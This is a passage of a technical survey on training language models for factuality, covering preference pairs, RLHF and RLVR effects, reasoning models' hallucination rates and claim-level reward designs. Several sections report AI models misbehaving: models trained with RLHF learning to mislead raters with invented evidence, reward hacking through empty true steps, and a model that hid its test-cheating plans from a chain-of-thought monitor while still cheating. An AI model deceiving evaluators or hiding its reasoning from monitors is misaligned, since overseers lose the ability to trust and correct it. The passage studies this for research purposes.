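Their remedy, APEFT, adds about 2,000 training pairs about single facts to the biography pairs. It breaks the biographies into atomic claims and asks the model repeatedly whether each claim is true. When the model's verdicts on a claim differ, APEFT pairs a right one with a wrong one. As the table shows, Llama-2 improved further on all four tests. Llama-3 recovered some of its losses on false premises and did better on short questions, but its long answers became less accurate than with DPO alone. On FAVA,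 this happened with all five training methods. Training a model to judge single statements seems to help most with similar tasks.

When Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs, long-answer scores soon levelled off and accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. Pairs with a moderate gap in FActScore between the two answers generalised best.

### Why preferred answers tend to be shorter

Ranking two answers to the same prompt by precision can also favour the shorter one, because a model tends to begin with what is best known and then move on to details it is less sure of. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* asked a model for biographies of different lengths and found that about 94.5% of claims were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

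DPO's loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, which can strengthen the effect because a longer answer has more terms to shift. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 400. Raising the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.01 improves the margin by 1, while lowering that of every rejected token by 0.01 improves it by 4. Most of the easy improvement therefore comes from making the long answer less likely. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found that training on pairs from the same source gave different results depending only on the difference in length between the two answers. The paper proposes comparing equal numbers of tokens sampled from each answer.

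Training on these pairs tends to shorten answers, but not always. When Tian and colleagues scored biographies against Wikipedia to build pairs, the trained model's biographies contained more claims than the imitation model's. In Lin and colleagues' tests, accuracy pairs alone made biographies about 5% shorter but FAVA answers 21% longer, a smaller increase than the 69% from instruction-following pairs. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), which ranks a model's answers by how consistent their claims are, found that preferred answers were usually shorter than rejected ones for Phi-3 and usually longer for Llama-3, so anyone building pairs this way has to measure the length difference for each model.

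Length matching keeps brevity from predicting which answer is preferred. A developer pairs only answers of similar length, or swaps the rejected answer for one closer in length to the preferred one. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization* swapped in shorter rejected answers for Phi-3 and longer ones for Llama-3. It also found that choosing the preferred answer by length alone, whether the longest or the shortest, reduced precision. So although shorter answers tend to be more accurate, brevity is a poor substitute for checking claims.

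Matching answers by length discards some useful pairs, since the best answer about an obscure person is often the shorter one. It also doesn't control for how much information each answer contains. If one 150-word biography makes 20 specific claims, 18 of them correct, and another of the same length makes 10 vague claims, all correct, the vague one wins and the model learns to be vague.

Scoring coverage as well as accuracy avoids this, provided that someone has listed what a good answer should contain. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, used such lists for medical questions. Each list had statements that an answer must include, such as the conditions a drug treats, and others that would be nice to include. GPT-4 wrote most of the reference answers and helped to extract the statements, after three doctors had compared its answers with those of medical experts and found them usable.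 An answer ranked higher if it included the required statements and resembled the reference answer, and lower if it contradicted any listed statement. Training ran in rounds, and the model from each round wrote the answers for the next. Jeong and colleagues report that 7-billion-parameter models trained this way matched medical experts' answers on their factuality measures. Those measures count an error only when it contradicts a listed statement, so an invented side effect that the list does not mention would not count.

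## Why do rewards for pleasing or correct answers produce confident errors?

Most of the training that turns a language model into a product rewards something other than factuality. RLHF rewards responses that people prefer. Training for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mostly rewards correct final answers to math and code problems. Either kind of training can make a model state more falsehoods, or state them more confidently.

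### Judges like long and assured answers

Checking a claim takes longer than reading it, so raters rely on cues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model fitted to people's choices can learn to reward the same qualities. The paper also cites a case in which a model trained on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, wrote longer responses of lower quality.

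Language models used as judges show similar preferences. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. On the difficult prompts of Factory-Hard, each model made about nine correct claims per response, but QwQ's precision was only 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen. QwQ therefore made many more unsupported claims, yet GPT-4o preferred its responses in 75.7% of comparisons. GPT-4o was rating how well each response followed the instruction, so structure or tone may explain some of those wins, but the extra unsupported claims evidently didn't count much against QwQ.

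RLHF can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 80%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF.

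Under the RLHF objective, a small error in the reward can make a model nearly certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" and "Beijing" a probability of 0.4 each as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, and a reward model mistakenly scores "Beijing" one point above every other response. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the objective gives "Beijing" a probability above 0.999.

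### Learning to convince raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

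They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using rewards that were not designed to encourage deception. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, given without a time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. For programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

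Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged answers to the passage questions, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. They did not know whether a response came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
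|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong outputs for the same question.

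When the trained model answered questions about a passage incorrectly, it defended its answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that contained subtle errors about cause and effect. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some passed every test the raters wrote but were still partly wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. The detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue. It did no better than chance on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

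The models were small and the raters had limited time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But people who supply preferences for RLHF typically have limited time too, and WebGPT also learned to present evidence that its raters would find convincing.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to compare a model's final answer with a reference, so style does not affect the reward. But *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that this training makes models stop replying that they cannot answer.

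They trained four models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess could therefore earn a reward but "I don't know" could not, which is Kalai and colleagues' general objection to right-or-wrong grading. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%, and the other three models each declined at most 1%.

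Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write these by deleting a key condition or making it vague, adding an impossible one, or removing the question. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest, but the altered version leaves out where the list starts. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. After training on the mixture instead, the same model replied that it didn't know.

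In this table, each cell gives the result after ordinary training and then after training on the mixture.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| MATH-500 problems solved | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
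| AMC competition problems solved | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. But when they made up 50% of the data for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The refusal rates in the second row don't show how often these models would decline an ordinary factual question that they could answer. The factual questions in that row have no known answer (one asks where all aliens are located), and every answerable question in the tests was mathematical. Song and colleagues took the high refusal rates as a sign that models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but a model that had learned to decline anything other than a calculation would have produced the same figures.

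### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Song and colleagues measured refusals. Other researchers compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on factual questions, and their results conflict even for the same pair of models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. The table combines results from Chen and colleagues, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*), and Li and Ng (2025, *The Hallucination Dilemma*).

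| Test | Measured by | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA, accuracy | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA, truthful answers | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| Six long-form sets, average precision | Chen and colleagues | 55.0% | 44.7% |

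R1 did better at recalling short facts and worse on the other tests. In HaluEval-QA, a model chooses between a true answer and a hallucinated one, and HalluQA is a Chinese test that resembles TruthfulQA. The split may arise because a long chain of thought gives a model more chances to retrieve a name or date, but also to reason its way to a misconception. The tests also use different measures, and plain accuracy would hide any extra wrong answers that R1 gave by declining less often.

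Chen and colleagues found that on long answers, the reasoning models QwQ 32B and R1 had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B and V3, respectively, on all six benchmarks. QwQ averaged 38.3% precision, against 51.4% for Qwen, but gave more correct claims per response (27.3 against 21.9). R1 was less precise than V3 and also gave fewer correct claims (27.0 against 30.7). GPT-4o still rated R1's responses better 55% of the time.

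Yao and colleagues argue that the training recipe decides the outcome. They sorted reasoning models into three groups:

- Four models, including R1, had first imitated examples of long reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning. All four beat their non-reasoning counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, by between 0.6 and 4.7 points.
- Three had gone through reinforcement learning alone. They lost between 5.6 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA, and two of them also lost accuracy on SimpleQA.
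- Five had only imitated a stronger model's reasoning. Their average over the two tests fell by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

Models in the last two groups more often repeated the same flawed reasoning in different words. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone also tended to give final answers that did not match their reasoning. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a failure in answering, with the facts still in the model. Li and Ng's results may have the same explanation. A small model that had imitated R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between the two answers would score about 50%.

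OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an exception to Li and Ng's conclusion that reasoning training increases hallucination. It beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three of their tests, for example by 70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval-QA. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, treats the effect of reasoning training on hallucination as unsettled for models with the full recipe. An October 2026 review, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, says the underlying problem with such comparisons is that the training data, rewards and optimisation method all differ between the two models.

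Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *FARCA*, training the same small model with the same algorithm, GRPO, and changing only the training questions. Training on mathematics alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 30.4% to 18.1%, while training on mathematics plus 2,000 factual questions raised it to 42.6%. A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern, falling from 22.9% to 14.2% with mathematics alone and rising to 35.6% with the mixture. This supports Chen and colleagues' guess that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training concentrates on mathematics and code.

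Some newer models make fewer errors when they reason for longer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,925 questions without web search, both with little reasoning and with a lot. Each question described a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which of the two it was.

| Errors | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
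|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates can't be compared with those of the other models. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude gave the correct facts about both scientists in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. With more reasoning, that error rate fell to under 3%, so much of the benefit of reasoning came from using facts the model already had.

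These results concern how long a model reasons when in use, so they do not show how training changed it. The questions also forced a choice between two names, so the models could not invent details or decline to answer. On this evidence, the blanket claim that reasoning models hallucinate more is out of date, but the test does not contradict Chen and colleagues' results for long answers.

### Noise, randomness and dead ends

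Li and Ng give a three-part mathematical explanation of why a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise might produce hallucinations.

The first concerns noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer adds nothing to the update, while a correct one adds a vector g that makes the answer more probable. The average update is p·g, with a variance of roughly p(1 − p)‖g‖². If p is 0.01, then 99 samples in 100 have no effect and the other causes a jump. The standard deviation is then about ten times the average. As p shrinks, the noise grows relative to the average update. The variance itself is largest at p = 0.5 by Li and Ng's formula, although they say it is extremely high when p is small.

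Second, a model that seldom finds the correct answer must keep randomly trying different answers, or it will never receive a reward to learn from. This requires it to spread its probability over many answers, so it will often produce a false one.

In the third part, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets stuck. It always scores 0, so every update is zero and training can't change its answer. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum. GRPO's unanimous groups, from which the policy learns nothing, are an example.

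The account explains why training may fail to remove an error better than it explains why training would add one. Its second part shows what a model needs to find correct answers, but does not show that training makes the model's answers more random. All three parts apply equally to mathematics, where the same kind of reward raises accuracy. The account also fits poorly with Xie and colleagues' results, because their model became more truthful when they added factual questions and kept a right-or-wrong reward for the answer. The choice of training questions seems to have mattered more than the form of the reward.

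### Rewarding each step

Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect steps in its reasoning. A reward based on the final answer doesn't penalize such steps if the answer happens to be right.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared how often small reasoning models' answers and reasoning steps were faithful to a supplied text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1 gave faithful answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. The share rose to 39% when only steps that mattered to the answer were counted. The false steps could also lead to unfaithful answers later. For cases where the answer was right but the reasoning was not, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions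 based on the false steps, and 59% of these questions received unfaithful answers. They kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, so ordinary questions would produce fewer failures.

Several research groups have responded by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Their methods differ mainly in how the result of a check affects training.

FSPO, Li and Ng's method, uses an automatic verifier to compare each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one, such as "Wait", 0. FSPO adds the average to the reward for the answer, then adjusts GRPO's advantages sentence by sentence. If a response has an advantage of 0.8 but one of its sentences contradicts the evidence, the tokens in that sentence get −0.8 instead. If a response has a negative advantage, the tokens in a supported sentence get a positive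 one. Training with FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500. The training data included 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions, so the sentence scores do not account for all of the improvement, but FSPO also beat plain GRPO on the same data.

**KnowRL** (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 2 points. A wrong answer gets −1 plus a fact reward, which is the number of supported facts in the reasoning divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1. A correct answer earns the full 2 points even if its reasoning is false, so the reward doesn't penalize lucky guesses. False facts don't lower the reward for a wrong answer either, because only supported facts are counted. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates about 1,800 examples of R1's reasoning. With both stages, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already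 learned from R1 improved from 1.92% to 4.56% on SimpleQA, but it reached 3.73% when imitation was followed by a reward for correct formatting alone. Without the imitation stage, the full reward lowered the score to 1.34%. These scores exclude questions the model declined to answer, a practice that Amatya and colleagues found had made a published KnowRL model look better than it was.

FaithRL, a method from Nie and colleagues, scores each sentence for faithfulness to the supplied text, but only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, it penalises the whole chain of thought. When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, FaithRL also has the model continue again from just before it, so that training can directly compare the bad continuation with a new one. Across five sets of questions, 90.1% of the answers from Qwen3-1.7B were faithful before training, 81.8% after plain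 GRPO and 91.5% after FaithRL. The gain over the original model is small, and FaithRL's main achievement was to avoid the drop in faithfulness seen with GRPO while raising answer accuracy from 69.3% to 73.7%.

Rewarding faithful sentences led to a familiar form of reward hacking, in which the model learned to write steps that were true but added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore subtract points when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, with a larger penalty for each further repetition. They also penalise repeated phrases.

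**FARCA**, Xie and colleagues' method, addresses two weaknesses of scoring whole sentences. A sentence may mix true and false facts, and the verifier may be wrong. FARCA splits the reasoning into atomic claims and traces each one back to the tokens that express it. To judge how far to trust a verdict, it removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checks the claim again. A verdict that hardly changes probably did not depend on the evidence, so it gets less weight. The advantage for the claim's tokens becomes

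(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

where A is the advantage of the whole response, r is the verifier's score between −1 and 1, and w is the weight. Suppose A is 1 and the verifier scores a claim at −0.8. If removing the evidence changes that score by 0.38, w is 0.75 and the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.35, so training makes them less likely. If the score does not change at all, w is 0.31 and they keep a positive advantage of 0.44.

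Xie and colleagues compared three of the methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 1.3 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, mathematics only | 18.1 | 0.8 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, mathematics and factual questions | 42.6 | 2.5 | 53.2 |
| KnowRL | 42.0 | 2.4 | 51.8 |
| FSPO | 35.5 | 1.6 | 36.2 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 3.6 | 63.2 |

(They also tested a method called FaithRL, which is different from Nie and colleagues' method of the same name.) FARCA gained 15 points on TruthfulQA over the untrained model. Plain GRPO gained 12 points on the same questions without checking steps, and KnowRL and FSPO scored lower. Researchers often get better results with their own method than with rival methods, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Adding factual questions had a large effect whichever method ranks first. The SimpleQA scores show that none of these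 methods gave a model of this size much knowledge to recall.

All four methods act on the reasoning that a model writes down, which may differ from the process that produces its answer, so penalising that reasoning can change what the model writes more than what it does. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed a plan to pass the tests by cheating. The model learned to hide such plans and still cheated often. A penalty on unsupported sentences could similarly teach a model to leave guesses out of its written reasoning but still act on them, although the experiment studied cheating rather than false claims. Reasoning with fewer unsupported sentences is therefore weak evidence of a more factual model unless a separate check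 shows that the final answers have also improved.

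## What happens when the share of correct claims becomes the reward?

Methods that check reasoning steps usually base much of their reward on matching a known answer. Long responses have no known answer to match, so the obvious substitute is factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. Several groups have used precision, or something close to it, as the reward and found that a model can raise it without giving better responses.

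### When is another claim worth making?

A short derivation shows what a precision reward encourages. Suppose S of a response's T claims are correct, so its precision is P = S/T. The model adds one more claim, which has a probability p of being correct. The expected precision becomes (S + p)/(T + 1), and the change is

(S + p)/(T + 1) − S/T = (p − P)/(T + 1)

Adding a claim raises a response's expected precision only if the probability that the claim is correct is higher than the response's current precision. A response with 18 correct claims out of 20 has a precision of 90%. If the model adds a claim it is 80% sure of, the expected precision falls to 89.5%, even though the claim is probably true and the reader might want it.

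A model maximizes this reward by stating only the claim it is surest of, since every less certain claim lowers the average. Training may not reach this extreme, because GRPO can only reinforce short responses that the policy samples, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The effect on length also depends on the model's starting precision. If 45% of its claims are correct, adding any claim with better than even odds raises the expected score, so the reward can favour extra claims early in training and discourage them later.

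*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment with a reward close to the share of correct claims alone. A small model estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and the reward for Qwen2.5-14B was mainly the average of these estimates, with smaller terms for format, length and general quality. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall at K = 32 fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, or from roughly 21 supported claims per response to 12. On LongFact, by contrast, precision rose by 11 points and recall hardly changed. An automatic judge still preferred the trained model's responses in only 36.8% of comparisons on LongFact and 15.3% on the harder Factory prompts.

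Rewarding the number of claims as well can offset the loss. In the same paper, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with FActScore alone as the reward reached 64.7% precision and 47.2% recall on LongWiki, and won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. When the reward also counted claims, precision fell to 56.8%, but recall rose to 61.6% and the win rate to 70.3%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead combines an all-or-nothing reward for accuracy with a penalty based on information density.

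### RLFH: a reward for each claim

A single score for a whole response does not indicate which claims earned it. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, introduced a method called RLFH that places a separate reward on each claim. Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy answers a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.
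2. A judging model splits the answer into sentences and extracts the claims from each one.
3. The judge compares each claim with Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for correct and wrong claims that the answer hedges. It also rates how informative the claim is, from 1 to 5.
4. A program finds the words in the answer that express the claim and puts the claim's reward on the last of those tokens.
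5. PPO updates the policy.

The truth reward is positive for correct claims and negative for wrong or unverifiable ones. Its size depends on the claim's informativeness, so a mistake about a central fact costs more than a mistake about a minor one. Each sentence also earns a second reward:

β log( 1 + max( ε, G ) )

Here G is the sentence's total informativeness score, ε sets a floor and β is a weight. The logarithm makes each further claim in a sentence add less than the one before, and it penalizes sentences that contain nothing informative. Wen, Lu and colleagues added this term to stop the policy from declining most questions or answering very briefly.

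RLFH adds up the separate rewards for each claim instead of averaging them, so the model gains from making a claim whenever that claim's expected reward is positive, however accurate the rest of the answer is. If a correct claim earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, a model with 90% precision would still gain from adding any claim with more than a 50% chance of being correct.

The first experiments trained Vicuna-7B only on HotpotQA questions, with Mixtral, a larger model, as the judge. The biographies therefore test whether the effect carries over to a different task.

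| Vicuna-7B | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Questions answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before | 7.4 | 6.3 | 91.0% | 56.9% |
| HotpotQA, after RLFH | 13.1 | 8.3 | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Biographies, before | 15.7 | 27.7 | 83.0% | 34.7% |
| Biographies, after RLFH | 18.1 | 19.2 | 69.2% | 47.4% |

The trained model gave fuller answers but seemed to decline more than a third of the HotpotQA questions. Wen, Lu and colleagues attribute some of these apparent refusals to measurement error, because FActScore detects refusals by typical phrases and can mistake an uncertain answer for a refusal. The rest were real refusals, mostly of questions that the model had answered badly before training. The advantage over offline training was small. Tian and colleagues' offline method, applied to the same model, scored 64.7% on HotpotQA while answering 94.5% of the questions, and 45.7% on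 biographies.

Rewarding each claim separately added little to the score. When RLFH combined the same judgements into one reward for the whole response, FActScore on HotpotQA rose 7.0 points to 63.9%, compared with a gain of 8.6 points from separate rewards. The choice of judge had a much larger effect on what the model wrote. With Vicuna-7B as the judge, the trained model scored 69.7% and made 4.2 correct claims per response, compared with 65.5% and 13.1 with Mixtral. Of the six judges tested, the one that led to the highest FActScore also led to the fewest correct claims.

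In the February 2025 revision of *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) removed the separate judge. They had the policy judge its own claims against the retrieved passages, and used a larger model to score the final results.

| | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Questions answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
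| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 48.7% → 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 46.7% → 52.3% |

Llama and Qwen both became more accurate. Llama's answers lost little detail, but Qwen's improvement came partly from answers that included less information, despite the informativeness reward. When a policy judges its own output, training also changes the judge, so errors in the verdicts could grow. The separate model used for scoring would reveal some of that drift, but it cannot prevent it.

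### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance together

Chen and colleagues rewarded whole responses, and their early experiments showed that a response could be precise and detailed but barely address the question, a problem that counting claims does not solve. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

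Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [preferred to the base model's answer]

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before factuality training, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the same base model, which writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two. A response scores −1 if it does not put its reasoning and answer in the required format.

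The reward weights detail by λ and relevance by μ. The main model uses μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, so it has no explicit reward for detail. For a response with 30 supported claims out of 40, winning the comparison adds about as much reward as correcting four false claims.

The "+1" in the denominator prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims, but it also favours longer answers. One correct claim out of one scores 0.50, while 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. The effect is the same as adding one wrong claim to every response before calculating precision. By a similar derivation to the one for precision, a further claim raises the expected score if its probability of being correct exceeds the current score, F/(T + 1). The table applies both scores to a model that can make five claims, ordered from most to least certain.

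| Claims stated | Chance that the newest is correct | Expected precision | Expected F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Precision is highest with one claim, and the modified score is highest with four. The effect shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Adding a 51st correct claim to a response with no errors raises its modified score by less than 0.001.

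### Making the checker fast enough

Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per response from two minutes to under five seconds by extracting claims from all the sentences at once, running the searches concurrently, and then verifying all the claims together. This speed required 32 high-end GPUs running copies of Llama 3.3 70B just to extract and check claims. Training and sampling used another 40.

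Most of these speed gains seem to come from parallel processing. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, VeriScore took 234 seconds per response when its steps ran one after another and 11 seconds when they ran in parallel, with about 33 searches either way.

For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which extracts and verifies claims with different models from the version used in training. A high score is therefore less likely to mean that the trained model had merely learned the quirks of one checker, although both versions follow the same procedure and use the same search engine.

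### Imitation, DPO and GRPO compared

Chen and colleagues first tried using a language model to pick out factual questions from real chatbot conversations, but it could not do so reliably. Instead, they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, guided by examples of real conversations and of factual questions.

The researchers used the first 3,000 questions for SFT. The base model wrote ten answers to each question, with a chain of thought before each answer, and was trained to imitate the one with the highest precision. The researchers then used the other 4,000 questions for either DPO or GRPO. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per question and paired the two with the largest gap in precision, provided that their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. For GRPO, the policy wrote four new answers to each question during training and received the reward described above.

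The table gives averages over their six sets of long-form prompts, with win rates against the base model.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Selecting for precision favours shorter answers even without reinforcement learning. In the SFT stage, choosing the most precise of ten answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Both later methods restored the detail and reached almost the same precision, but judges liked the DPO model's answers much less.

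Online training explains only part of that 16.6-point difference in win rate, because GRPO's reward also included a relevance term, while the DPO pairs were chosen without regard to relevance. An additional GRPO run without the relevance term had a win rate of 43.5%, which suggests that online training accounts for about 6 points of the difference and the relevance term for about 11.

### Which part of the reward does what?

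Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO training with different parts of the reward switched on.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
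| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this table, rewarding precision alone did not lead to shorter, less detailed answers, as the paper warns it does. With only the precision term, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 while the win rate fell to 43.5%, so the problem was that answers became less relevant. The "+1" may have helped prevent short answers at the start of training, but it has little effect on responses with 40 claims. The low starting precision better explains why answers did not get shorter, since a model that is right about half the time can raise its score by adding any claim it is fairly sure of.

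Adding the detail term without the relevance term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the responses and found that the model had included more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. These statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail, and only the win rate reflected the loss of relevance.

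The relevance term restored the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per response. With the heavier weight on detail, the model produced 88% more supported claims than the base model, but the win rate again fell below 50%.

This table gives only one result for each setting, so small differences may not be reliable. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. A term that small seems unlikely to have produced the eight extra claims by itself, so some of the increase may be chance variation between training runs.

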